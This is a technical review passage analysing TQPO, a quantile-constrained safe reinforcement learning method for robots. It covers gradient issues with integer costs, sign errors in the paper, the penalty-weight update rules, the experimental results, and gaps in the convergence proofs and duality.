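The derivation requires a smooth F. Li and colleagues call this a minor assumption, but the robots in their experiments incur a cost of 1 at each step with a collision. If the algorithm adds up these costs without discounting, C is always a whole number. F is then flat between whole numbers, where the density is zero, and jumps at whole numbers, where the density doesn't exist. As the policy changes gradually, the quantile stays constant and then jumps to the next whole number, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

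Suppose the number of collisions follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with mean m. As m increases from about 9.25 to 10.04, the violation probability at d = 15 rises from 2.7% to 5.0%, but the 0.95-quantile stays at 15. When m passes 10.04, the quantile jumps to 16.

Following the update without the density downhill still makes violations rarer here. At m = 10, the average of 1{C > 15} times the log-probability gradient is 0.035, which is exactly the rate at which the violation probability rises with m. But the argument that the update has the same direction as ∇q no longer applies, because ∇q is zero, so the update has to be justified as a gradient of the violation probability instead.

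The staircase also affects the penalty weight λ. A rule that adjusts λ in proportion to q − d does not change it anywhere in the range from 9.25 to 10.04. Training may therefore settle at a violation probability of 3% when the designer allowed 5%, and so lose some reward.

A running estimate of q causes another difficulty. An episode that costs exactly 15 counts as above the quantile when q is 14.99, but not when q is 15.01. At m = 10, this difference changes the share of penalised episodes from 8.3% to 4.9%. Under an update rule like QPO's, the estimate fluctuates around 15 and the share averages 5% over time, but individual updates alternate between two gradients.

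*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* deals with a related problem by distinguishing a lower and an upper quantile, which differ when the cumulative distribution function is flat at exactly the chosen level. When the goal is to maximise the lower quantile of a reward, minimising the probability of a return at or below the optimal value can select the wrong policy. Suppose policy A gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and policy B gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A is better because its lower median is 1, while B's is 0. But the probability of a reward of at most 1 is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, which favours B. The comparison has to use a threshold just below 1. An upper limit on cost doesn't have this problem if only costs strictly above the limit are penalised, because Pr(C > 15) ≤ ε is exactly the quantile constraint at d = 15.

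A designer could also smooth the steps in the cost's distribution function by adding an independent uniform random number between 0 and 1 to each episode's cost. The function then rises in a straight line between consecutive whole numbers, and its slope between 15 and 16 is the probability that the original cost C is 15. A limit of 16 on the 0.95-quantile of the new cost is equivalent to the original limit of 15. For the Poisson cost with m = 10, the new quantile is 15.96, just within the limit, and it changes with every small change in m.

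These effects matter more when the steps are high relative to ε. In the Poisson example, the step at 15 is 3.5 percentage points high and ε is 5 percentage points, so the distortion is large. If the costs were instead roughly exponential with the same quantile, each step near 15 would be only about one percentage point high. Discounting breaks most of the remaining ties because later collisions cost less, but episodes without collisions still all cost zero. If more than 95% of episodes have no collisions, the 0.95-quantile is zero regardless of the costs in the rest.

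## Direct quantile gradients and an adaptive penalty weight (TQPO, 2024)

TQPO uses the sampled gradient of the quantile in PPO. It omits QCPO's quantile network, Weibull tail and density-ratio weights, and checks only whether each sample's cost exceeds a running estimate of the quantile. Li and colleagues also change the rule for the penalty weight λ because they think it otherwise rises too far early in training and then takes too long to fall.

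### The training loop

One iteration of TQPO runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy, collect a batch of samples, and compute the (1−ε)-quantile q̂ of their costs.
2. Train the value network V, which predicts the return.
3. Move the running estimate of the quantile: q ← q + α(q̂ − q), with α between 0 and 1.
4. Update θ by PPO with the advantage A = r + γV(s′) − V(s) − λ · 1{C > q}.
5. Update the penalty weight: λ ← max{λ + η(q − d), 0}.

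Suppose λ is 2 and an action has a reward advantage of 0.5. If the sample's cost exceeds q, the action's weight is −1.5 and PPO makes the action less likely. Otherwise the weight is 0.5. The penalty does not depend on the size of the excess, as in the chance-constrained algorithm of Chow and colleagues. Li and colleagues consider that algorithm too inefficient for practical use because it updates the policy only once per batch. The penalty also omits the density at the quantile, which Li and colleagues regard as hard to estimate, citing Jiang and colleagues.

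Step 3 smooths the noise in the batch quantile. With α = 0.1, a batch whose quantile is 50 too high raises q by only 5. But the smoothing also makes q slow to follow real changes. If the true quantile dropped suddenly from 60 to 15, q would still be at 31 after ten batches, and λ would keep rising in the meantime.

For a fixed policy, q settles near the average of the batch quantiles, which differs slightly from the true quantile. In a batch of 12 episodes, as in QCPO, the 0.95-quantile is the highest cost. For an exponential cost with mean m, the highest of 12 costs averages 3.10m, while the true 0.95-quantile is 3.00m. QPO's update avoids this bias at any batch size because it counts how often an outcome falls below q.

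### The sign of the penalty

Step 4 penalises samples with C > q, as the quantile's gradient requires. Li and colleagues print the opposite condition, C ≤ q, in the gradient of the distribution function, the gradient of the Lagrangian and the PPO advantage. This condition appears in both the preprint and the AAAI proceedings version.

Following the printed formula would drive costs up, but the trained policies stayed within the limit in 89% to 95% of episodes. The code used in the experiments therefore almost certainly penalised samples with C > q.

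The printed algorithm has a second sign error. The PPO loss is written with a minus sign, so it should be minimised, but the update adds its gradient to θ instead of subtracting it. Together, the two errors would make low-cost episodes more likely but also drive the return down. Anyone who implements TQPO from the paper has to correct both.

### Visited states or whole episodes

Li and colleagues define the distribution F over the visited states s₀, s₁ and so on, where each state contributes the cost from that state onward. However, a designer usually wants to limit the cost of a whole episode, which is the cost from s₀ alone.

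Without discounting, the cost still to come can only fall as an episode goes on. The quantile over visited states is therefore never above the quantile over episodes, and it can meet the limit when the quantile over episodes does not. Suppose every episode has 16 evenly spaced collisions and the limit is 15. More than 15 collisions lie ahead only until the first one happens, so the remaining cost exceeds 15 in about 6% of visited states. The 0.9-quantile over states is then 15, which meets the limit even though every episode exceeds it.

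The choice also affects the policy update. In the printed advantage, the penalty on an action depends on the cost from its own state onward. This would be a harmless way to reduce noise if the constraint were on expected cost, because an action cannot change the cost already incurred. But past cost helps determine whether the total crosses a threshold. If the robot reaches the junction with an accumulated cost of 12 and takes the short route, which adds 5, its total of 17 exceeds the limit of 15. With q at 15, the action is not penalised, because only the 5 is compared with q.

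The program probably used whole-episode costs to update λ, since TQPO's reported safety probabilities are within two percentage points of their targets. If λ had followed the quantile over visited states, more than the permitted share of episodes would usually have exceeded the limit, as in the example with 16 collisions. This inference does not hold if the reported safety probability also refers to visited states, and the paper does not define it precisely enough to rule that out.

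### Why the penalty weight overshoots

With d = 15, a quantile of 60 raises λ by 45η in one update, while a perfectly safe policy has a quantile of zero and lowers λ by 15η. Since costs are never negative, 15η is the largest possible decrease per update, but the increase has no upper limit.

Suppose the quantile falls steadily from 60 to the limit of 15 over the first 40 updates. Its excess over the limit averages 22.5, so λ climbs by about 900η and peaks just as the policy meets the limit. If the policy is then too cautious and its quantile is 12, each update lowers λ by 3η, and undoing the rise takes 300 updates. Li and colleagues plot about 400 epochs of training, so the agent would spend most of that time giving up reward to be safer than the constraint requires.

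PPO-Lag has the same asymmetry in a milder form. An exponential cost with a 0.95-quantile of 60 has a mean of 20, so a constraint on the mean would raise λ by 5η where the quantile constraint raises it by 45η. The asymmetry is stronger under a chance constraint, where λ follows the gap between the violation probability and ε. For the same exponential cost, 47% of episodes exceed the threshold of 15, so the gap is 0.42 at ε = 0.05, while a perfectly safe policy has a gap of −0.05. λ therefore rises more than eight times as fast as it can ever fall, compared with three times for the quantile constraint.

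### The tilted rates

Li and colleagues replace the constant η with two rates. Let p be the share of quantile estimates that lie at or below d, which the algorithm re-estimates in every epoch, and let δ be a small positive number. The rates are

η₊ = (p + δ)/(1 + δ)  if q ≥ d,  and  η₋ = (1 − p + δ)/(1 + δ)  if q < d.

Early in training, every estimate is above d and p is 0. With δ = 0.1, λ then rises at a rate of 0.09 and would fall at a rate of 1. When half the estimates are above d, both rates are 0.55. When all are below d, the upward rate is 1 and the downward rate is 0.09. Li and colleagues put the early rates at about 0.1 and 0.9, a ratio of nine, but their formula gives a ratio of eleven.

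In the earlier example, λ would reach about 490 by the time the quantile reaches the limit at a constant rate of 0.55, but 82 over the same path at a rate of 0.09. After that, a quantile of 12 would at first lower λ by almost 3 per update, compared with 1.6 at the constant rate.

The average change in λ shows where the rule comes to rest. Consider a stretch of training in which p is roughly constant. Let a be the average excess q − d in the updates where q is above the limit, and b the average shortfall d − q in the updates where it is below. The average of q − d over all updates is then D = (1−p)a − pb. A constant rate gives an average change of

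η · D,

which is zero when the quantile equals the limit on average. With the tilted rates, updates above the limit contribute (1−p) · η₊ · a and updates below it contribute −p · η₋ · b. Inserting the two rates and collecting terms gives

[p(1−p)(a − b) + δD] / (1 + δ).

If δ is very small, this is zero when a = b, so λ stops changing when the average excess equals the average shortfall, however often each occurs. This fits the stated aim of a distribution of quantiles that is symmetric around the limit. The δ term adds a weak pull towards the ordinary condition D = 0.

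The table compares the two rules for δ = 0.1 and a constant rate of 0.55.

| Recent quantile estimates | p | a | b | D | Average change in λ, constant rate | Average change in λ, tilted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far above the limit | 0 | 45 | – | 45 | 24.5 | 4.1 |
| Mostly above | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Mostly just above, sometimes well below | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
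| Mostly just below, sometimes well above | 0.75 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| All well below | 1 | – | 10 | −10 | −5.5 | −0.9 |

In the third row, the tilted rule lowers λ even though the quantile exceeds the limit on average and in four out of five updates. In the fourth row, it raises λ although the quantile is right on average, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary. This pattern is quite plausible late in training, because a batch quantile depends on a few high-cost episodes and tends to be high occasionally.

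In the last row, the policy has been too cautious for so long that all the estimates behind p lie below the limit. λ then falls six times more slowly than at the constant rate, even though the tilt is meant to correct excessive caution. The tilt speeds up recovery only while the estimates still include enough values from the unsafe period. How long that lasts depends on how many past epochs are used to compute p, and the description of the method does not give this number.

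### The price of a slow start

Because the upward rate is low, the agent responds weakly to violations when they are most frequent. Suppose the quantile is 60 and the agent changes its behaviour only once λ reaches 100. This takes 5 updates at a constant rate of 0.55 and 25 updates at 0.09. With 12 episodes per batch and an exponential cost, the 20 additional batches contain about 110 episodes that exceed the limit.

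In a simulator, these episodes use nothing but computing time, and the designer cares only about the trained policy. A robot learning on real hardware would physically undergo each of those collisions. A lower constant η would respond to violations just as weakly early on, but it would also respond more slowly later, when the tilted rule can raise λ at a rate of up to 1.

A lucky batch also has a disproportionate effect early in training. If q dips to 10 while p is still close to zero, λ falls by nearly 5, more than it gained in an update at a quantile of 60. Smoothing q makes such dips rare but increases the delay.

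### Feedback control of the penalty weight

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, dealt with overshoot in the opposite way, by making λ react more strongly to a violation while it lasts. They treat λ as the control input to a system whose output is the measured cost. The usual update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit. Because λ is then at its highest, the cost continues to fall below the limit, and only then does λ start to decline. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, they saw the cost and λ oscillate throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

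Their remedy is a PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Let Δ be the current average cost minus d, and let I be the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at zero or above. Then

λ = max{K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D · (rise in cost since the last batch)⁺, 0}.

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the ordinary update. The proportional term responds to the present violation. If K_P is 1, an excess of 45 immediately adds 45 to λ, and that addition disappears once the excess is gone. The derivative term raises λ when costs are rising, even before they reach the limit.

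A one-parameter model shows why the proportional term stops oscillation. Let x be the excess cost, and suppose the reward is bx − ½ax² for positive constants a and b. The policy follows the gradient of the reward minus λx, so x changes at the rate b − ax − λ. Under integral control, λ grows at the rate K_I x. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

ẍ + aẋ + K_I x = 0,

where each dot stands for a derivative with respect to training time. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction a, and it oscillates when a² is less than 4K_I. With a proportional term, the friction becomes a + K_P. For a = 0.2 and K_I = 1, the system oscillates, and K_P = 2 is enough to stop it, since 2.2² = 4.84. For many parameters, Stooke and colleagues derive an analogous damping matrix in which the proportional term adds a positive semidefinite part.

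They tested the controller in Safety Gym, adding it to PPO with a limit on expected cost. On a hard task for the four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50, raising K_I alone made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the return fell. At K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, which left the agent little chance to learn from the reward. Adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation for every K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. In four tasks, the proportional term reduced the sum of violations over training across this wide range of settings. They ran each setting four times.

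One can apply this method to a quantile by replacing the average cost with q, but the proportional term passes measurement noise directly to λ, and an estimated quantile is noisier than an average. For example, an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 5 has a 0.95-quantile of 15. In batches of 12 episodes, the average cost has a standard deviation of 1.4, while the estimated 0.95-quantile has a standard deviation of 6.3. Stooke and colleagues already smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for expected cost. A quantile would need more smoothing, which would sacrifice some of the quick response the method is meant to provide.

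Peng, Duan and colleagues (2022) combined proportional and integral terms for chance constraints in the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian. In control engineering, integral separation means adding little or nothing to the controller's running sum while the error is large. The proportional term handles the early violations, and the sum does not build up a value that later has to come down. This addresses the same overshoot as the tilted rates, but avoids their weak early response. Li and colleagues cite this work on the over-caution that a large λ causes, but set the method aside because it is model-based and needs prior knowledge of the environment. However, the rule for λ can work from measured violations alone, so one could combine it with TQPO's policy update. Li and colleagues' experiments include neither this rule nor a PID controller.

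### How sensitive training is to λ

The evidence on PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary penalty weight, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task of driving a simulated car to a goal, the PID version had a mean cost of 13.7 during training, with a 0.9-quantile of 48 and a 0.99-quantile of 83. The ordinary version had a mean of 16.7 and quantiles of 51 and 64. A version with a CVaR constraint had a mean of 1.0 and quantiles of 0 and 39. Better control of λ brings the constrained quantity closer to its limit, but if that quantity is the mean, the tail can stay as heavy as before.

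Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) examined eight safety tasks in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that performance was highly sensitive to λ. The cost limit also affects how restrictive a constraint is, so a λ that suits one limit may not suit another. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the widely available software library OmniSafe, a large starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to a low reward and a small one can lead to violations, so users often struggle to find a compromise.

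Part of this sensitivity comes from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the λ that produces it becomes ten times as large, so the rates at which λ moves have to grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. On a simple Safety Gym task, learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The tilted rates have no such correction. As printed, they always lie between δ/(1+δ) and 1, so in a task with rewards in the thousands, λ could take a very long time to grow large enough to affect the policy.

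Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute oscillations and frequent violations under both the ordinary and the PID updates of λ to sensitive parameters and a built-in delay. They update λ with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of all unmodelled influences on a system and compensates for it. They report up to 74% fewer violations, with violations 89% smaller and average costs 67% lower. The lower average cost may mean lost reward, because if a baseline keeps its average cost at the limit, a cost 67% lower leaves two thirds of the permitted cost unused.

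### Experiments

Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO and PPO-Lag on the three tasks from the main part of the QCPO paper, including the two-button task, which they call SimpleEnv. They set the cost limit to 15, required 90% or 95% of episodes to be safe, and ran each algorithm with five random seeds. PPO-Lag kept its average cost near 15, as its constraint requires, but fewer than 70% of its episodes were safe. This agrees with the results of Jung and colleagues, who measured violation probabilities of about a third.

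For the two quantile-constrained algorithms, the results after training were as follows.

| Task and target | Return, QCPO | Return, TQPO | Safety, QCPO | Safety, TQPO | Hours, QCPO | Hours, TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6 | 16.1 | 92% | 89% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1 | 14.2 | 97% | 95% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0 | 14.4 | 91% | 90% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5 | 12.5 | 97% | 94% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
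| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 92% | 90% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43 | −0.66 | 94% | 93% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The abstract claims that TQPO "fully meets safety requirements", but three of its six results fall short of the target. The largest shortfall is on GremlinEnv, where 7% of episodes exceeded the limit instead of the permitted 5%. The reported spread is one percentage point. If that is the standard deviation over five seeds, the standard error of the average is about half a point, so the two-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two shortfalls are one point each and could be noise or rounding. QCPO missed its target once, by one point, and did better than the target in the other five cases.

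QCPO was usually safer than TQPO, which may explain part of its lower return. But on two of the tasks, TQPO with the 95% target was safer than QCPO with the 90% target and still earned more. On SimpleEnv, TQPO's safety was 95% against 92%, and its return was 14.2 against 8.6. On DynamicEnv, its safety was 94% against 91%, and its return was 12.5 against 10.0.

In GremlinEnv, QCPO was safe in 92% of episodes with a return of 0.33, while TQPO's results on either side were 90% with 0.77 and 93% with −0.66. Linear interpolation between those two results gives TQPO a return of about −0.2 at 92% safety, which is less than QCPO earned. The differences are too small to rank the algorithms, but they don't support the claim that TQPO is better on this task. A robot that stood still would earn zero, so neither algorithm learned anything useful at the 95% target.

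TQPO took about 10% less time to train on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to its not having to fit a distribution. On DynamicEnv, however, it took as long as QCPO at the 90% target and slightly longer at the 95% target.

### Which change made the difference

To separate the effects of the gradient and the tilt, Li and colleagues ran three further variants at the 95% target: QCPO with tilted rates, TQPO with an untilted rate, and TQPO with fixed rates of 0.2 upward and 0.8 downward.

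| Algorithm | Return, SimpleEnv | Safety, SimpleEnv | Return, DynamicEnv | Safety, DynamicEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| QCPO with tilt | 4.7 | 95% | 8.0 | 95% |
| TQPO without tilt | 10.3 | 96% | 5.3 | 95% |
| TQPO with fixed tilt | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

On SimpleEnv, most of the improvement came from replacing QCPO's policy update, which added 8.2 to the return without the tilt and 9.5 with it. The tilt added 2.6 to QCPO and 3.9 to TQPO. On DynamicEnv, the tilt helped more, adding 4.5 to QCPO and 7.2 to TQPO, while the new policy update added 1.8 without the tilt. QCPO with the tilt earned a higher return than TQPO without it, at the same safety level. The update rule for λ can therefore affect the return more than the method of estimating the gradient.

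QCPO's results also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion that it is safer than required because its assumed cost distribution biases the quantile. When they gave QCPO the tilted rates and left its estimator alone, its safety fell from 97% to exactly 95% on both tasks, and its return roughly doubled. If a biased quantile had caused the excess safety, changing the rates should not have removed it. A penalty weight λ that had not yet come down from its early peak explains both changes better. This explanation also fits QCPO's own rule for λ, which uses measured costs and so corrects errors in the estimator once λ has had time to settle.

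The fixed tilt was safe in only 92% of episodes on both tasks, and the average change in λ explains why. With rates of 0.2 and 0.8, λ stops moving on average when 0.2(1−p)a = 0.8pb, which means that the total excess above the limit is four times the total shortfall below it. If the quantile estimates vary normally with a standard deviation of 5, their average settles about 2.7 above the limit, so a fixed tilt leaves a lasting bias towards violation. The adaptive rates largely avoid this bias because they approach equality when the quantile is above the limit about as often as below. Li and colleagues also say that the fixed rates let λ fall too low late in training.

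The ablation includes only one untilted version of TQPO. The tilt changes the overall size of the updates as well as their symmetry, and a smaller constant rate would also have reduced the early overshoot. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, changing the constant rate within a single algorithm could turn an oscillating run into a stable one, or a stable run into one with a poor return. Without a similar sweep for TQPO, we cannot tell how much of the tilt's advantage a well-chosen constant rate would have achieved.

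## What the convergence proofs establish

Li and colleagues state a theorem that TQPO converges, with probability one, to the optimal solution of the quantile-constrained problem. This claim is far stronger than QCPO's improvement condition, which concerns a single update. The proof uses stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that follow a noisy signal in many small steps, and it assumes conditions that the algorithm in the experiments does not meet.

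### Updates at three speeds

A stochastic approximation algorithm repeats the update

x ← x + αₖ · (g(x) + noise),

where αₖ is the step size at update k. The standard theory puts two conditions on the step sizes. Their sum must be infinite, so that x can reach its target from any distance. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise adds only a finite total variance and its effect dies out. The sequence 1/k meets both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second. In the long run, x then follows the differential equation ẋ = g(x).

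In 1997 Borkar extended this theory to two variables that depend on each other and move at different speeds. The slower variable's step size has to become negligible compared with the faster one's. One can then treat the slower variable as fixed while the faster one settles, and the faster one as settled whenever the slower one moves. TQPO's quantile estimate q moves fastest, then θ, then λ, the same order as in Chow and colleagues' CVaR algorithm.

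Step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and k^(−1) would qualify. Each is k^(−0.2) times the one before, and this factor tends to zero slowly. It is still 0.30 after 400 updates, about the number of epochs in Li and colleagues' plots, and reaches 0.1 only after 100,000. In a run of realistic length, the speeds are well separated only if the designer also chooses suitable constants for the step sizes.

### The proof in order

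The first step holds θ fixed. The quantile estimate q then follows q̇ = q̂ − q, where q̂ is the quantile of a batch, and its distance from equilibrium shrinks as e^(−t). This step is sound, except that batch quantiles are slightly biased. For an exponentially distributed cost and batches of 12 episodes, the bias would lower the violation probability from 5% to 4.5%.

The second step holds λ fixed and treats q as having converged. The policy parameters θ then follow θ̇ = ∇L, where L is the Lagrangian E[R] − λ(q − d). If this equation has a unique equilibrium that solutions approach from every starting point, θ converges to it by Borkar's theorem. By a lemma, the maximum of L is such an equilibrium if L is strictly concave in θ.

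In the third step, λ changes while the policy stays optimal for the current λ. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of L over θ. For each θ, L is a straight line in λ, so D is a maximum of straight lines and therefore convex. The λ update descends D, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. For this step, Li and colleagues rely on standard results for constrained decision processes and on Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a margin.

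Slater's condition keeps λ finite. Suppose a safe policy has return R₀ and quantile q₀ < d. Its Lagrangian at the best weight λ* is R₀ + λ*(d − q₀), which cannot exceed D(λ*), so

λ* ≤ (D(λ*) − R₀) / (d − q₀).

Suppose a robot has a policy of standing still, which earns no reward and incurs no cost. If D(λ*) = 30 and d = 15, then λ* is at most 2. Without such a policy, λ might have to grow without bound.

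The final theorem lists four numbered assumptions and Slater's condition but omits strict concavity, which the second step depends on. If L is strictly concave for every λ, the conclusion is correct, but the class of problems is very narrow. Dividing L by λ and letting λ grow leaves d − q, which must therefore be concave, so the quantile is a convex function of θ. The theorem thus covers convex problems, for which Lagrangian methods have long had guarantees.

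### The assumptions and the algorithm as run

The proof replaces the PPO loss with the Lagrangian L and leaves out clipping, repeated steps on the same batch and errors in the value network. It also includes the density at the quantile, which TQPO omits. Without that density, the policy does not follow the gradient of L, so even if L were concave, that would not be enough to prove that the actual update converges.

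Li and colleagues assume that L is differentiable in θ. This fails when costs are whole numbers and undiscounted, because the quantile then changes in jumps. They also assume that a single constant limits how fast ∇L changes with θ, λ and q, for every λ ≥ 0. But ∇L contains the term λ∇q, so if ∇q differs between two policies, the difference in ∇L between them grows in proportion to λ. As printed, the assumption holds only if the quantile is linear in θ. An upper bound on λ, such as the one Chow and colleagues use, would fix this.

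The proofs also assume that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded. A network that chooses among finitely many actions can satisfy this if its parameters stay within a bounded set. A Gaussian policy, a common choice for continuous controls, violates it because the gradient with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/σ², and the action a can be arbitrarily large. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since theorems of this kind usually need only a finite variance.

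The step sizes are further from the theory. As printed, the tilted rates for λ do not shrink towards zero, so the sum of their squares is infinite and λ keeps responding to noise. λ's updates also do not become slow relative to the policy's.

This defect is easy to fix. Multiplying both tilted rates by a factor such as 1/k and letting the other step sizes shrink more slowly makes the noise in q vanish over time. λ then rises when the quantile is above d and falls when it is below. Because λ is a single number and D is convex, these updates reach the minimum of D however much the two rates differ, provided the other assumptions hold.

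The strict concavity assumption cannot be fixed in the same way for a neural network. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, reorders the parameters but leaves the policy, and therefore L, unchanged. If L were strictly concave, it would have only one maximum, so swapping units in the best network would have to leave its parameters unchanged. All units in each hidden layer would then be identical, and the network could do no more than one with a single unit per layer. Concavity fails even without hidden layers. If an action earns 1 and the policy picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the return is an S-shaped function of θ, which is concave only for θ above zero.

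Slater's condition is the most plausible of the assumptions, because a robot among fixed obstacles can usually avoid them by moving very little.

A weaker statement holds despite these objections. Suppose q, θ and λ converge, the limit of λ is positive, and the step sizes have an infinite sum. The quantile estimate must then converge to d, since λ would otherwise keep changing, so the policy meets the constraint. The policy is also stationary, meaning that a small change in θ has no first-order effect on its weighted objective. It may still be a poor local optimum, and the statement does not establish that training converges.

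### Zero duality gap for expected costs

Even an algorithm that finds the best policy for every λ can fail to solve the constrained problem. If a policy satisfies the constraint, −λ(q − d) is zero or positive, so the policy's Lagrangian is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore never below the highest return among policies that satisfy the constraint. The duality gap is the smallest value of D minus that return.

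For expected costs the gap is zero, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved for bounded rewards under Slater's condition. They work with the occupation measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

σ(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Expected return and expected cost are both linear in the occupation measure σ. The expected cost, for example, is the sum of σ(s, a) c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1−γ. The set of possible occupation measures is also convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose expected return and expected cost are both halfway between theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which, together with Slater's condition, rules out a duality gap.

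A neural network cannot represent every policy, but a flexible one loses little. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of 0.01 in each state. The smallest dual value is then below the best return by at most the largest one-step reward plus the penalty weight times the largest one-step cost. Paternain and colleagues warn that most networks in use are not this flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution.

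They also prove that λ approaches the minimum of the dual function D if, for every λ, the learning algorithm gets close to the global maximum of the Lagrangian. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers that constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding the right multipliers. But the convergence theorem concerns the value of D, not the last policy. At the best λ, several policies can maximise the Lagrangian, and some may break the constraint.

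### Why the proof does not carry over

The occupation measure does not determine the distribution of the total cost. Suppose an agent acts twice, each time choosing between a risky action that costs 10 and a safe one that costs nothing. One agent tosses a coin before the first step and takes the same action at both steps, so its total cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability. A second agent tosses a new coin at each step, so its total cost is 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. Both agents have the same occupation measure and a mean total cost of 10, but with a limit of d = 15, the first exceeds the limit in 50% of episodes and the second in 25%.

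For a violation probability, this obstacle disappears if the policy takes the accumulated cost as an input. A violation can then be treated as a final cost of 1, whose expectation is linear in the enlarged occupation measure, so the theorem applies. Paternain and colleagues tested a constraint of this kind on a grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly vanished when an exact search found the best policy for each λ, and it shrank more slowly with single policy-gradient steps.

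A quantile remains nonlinear even then. Suppose there are two new policies, A with a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, and B with zero reward and zero cost. The agent follows A with probability p and B otherwise. With d = 15 and ε = 0.1, the violation probability is p. The 0.9-quantile of the cost is 0 for p up to 0.1 and 20 for any larger p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.1, with an expected return of 1.

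The quantile Lagrangian is 10p − λ(q − 15). Its maximum is 1 + 15λ among choices with p ≤ 0.1, reached at p = 0.1, and 10 − 5λ among choices with p > 0.1, reached at p = 1. D(λ) is the larger of these two values, and it is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 0.45. Its value there is 7.75, far above the constrained optimum of 1, even though B easily satisfies Slater's condition.

If the constraint is p ≤ 0.1, the Lagrangian is 10p − λ(p − 0.1). Its maximum, D(λ), is 10 − 0.9λ for λ below 10 and 0.1λ for λ above 10, so the smallest value of D is 1, at λ = 10.

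| Constraint | Best permitted return | Smallest dual value | λ at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9-quantile at most 15 | 1 | 7.75 | 0.45 |
| Violation probability at most 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The second and third constraints permit the same values of p, but the best return changes differently with each limit. It rises linearly with the permitted probability ε, as 10ε. It is a step function of the quantile limit, equal to 1 for limits below 20 and 10 for limits of 20 or more. The dual value lies on the straight line joining the step's corners, from 1 at a limit of 0 to 10 at a limit of 20, so it is 7.75 at a limit of 15.

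Duality gaps can also arise without quantile constraints. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with expected costs in which a policy must meet the limit under every transition probability in some range. The gap is positive but vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### How λ makes training cycle

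Suppose the agent finds the best policy for each λ, and λ rises or falls by 0.01 times the gap between the quantile and 15. When λ is below 0.45, the best policy always chooses A, so the quantile is 20 and λ rises by 0.05. When λ is above 0.45, the best choice is p = 0.1, so the quantile is 0 and λ falls by 0.15. Starting at 0.02, λ climbs to 0.47 and then cycles through 0.32, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.47.

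Over a cycle, the quantile averages exactly 15, so the changes to λ cancel out and the cycle repeats. The return averages 7.75, the dual value. But in three out of four updates the agent always follows A, and the average violation probability is 77.5%. Smaller steps bring λ closer to 0.45, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes.

With the probability constraint, the policy also jumps between A and B, because A is best when λ is below 10 and B is best when it is above. λ now rises by 0.9 when the agent follows A and falls by 0.1 when it follows B, so the agent follows A for one update in ten. The average violation probability is therefore the permitted 10%, and the average return is the optimal 1. A designer could achieve these averages by storing the successive policies and drawing one at random for each episode. Under the quantile constraint, drawing policies this way would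 break the limit in 77.5% of episodes.

TQPO combines the two forms. Its policy update penalises the probability of exceeding q, while its λ follows the quantile. While the estimate q stays below 20, the policy update favours A when λ is below 10 and B when λ is above 10. If the policy adapts fully to each λ, as the proof assumes, λ rises by 5 units under A and falls by 15 under B. TQPO then uses A three quarters of the time, and the violation probability averages 75%.

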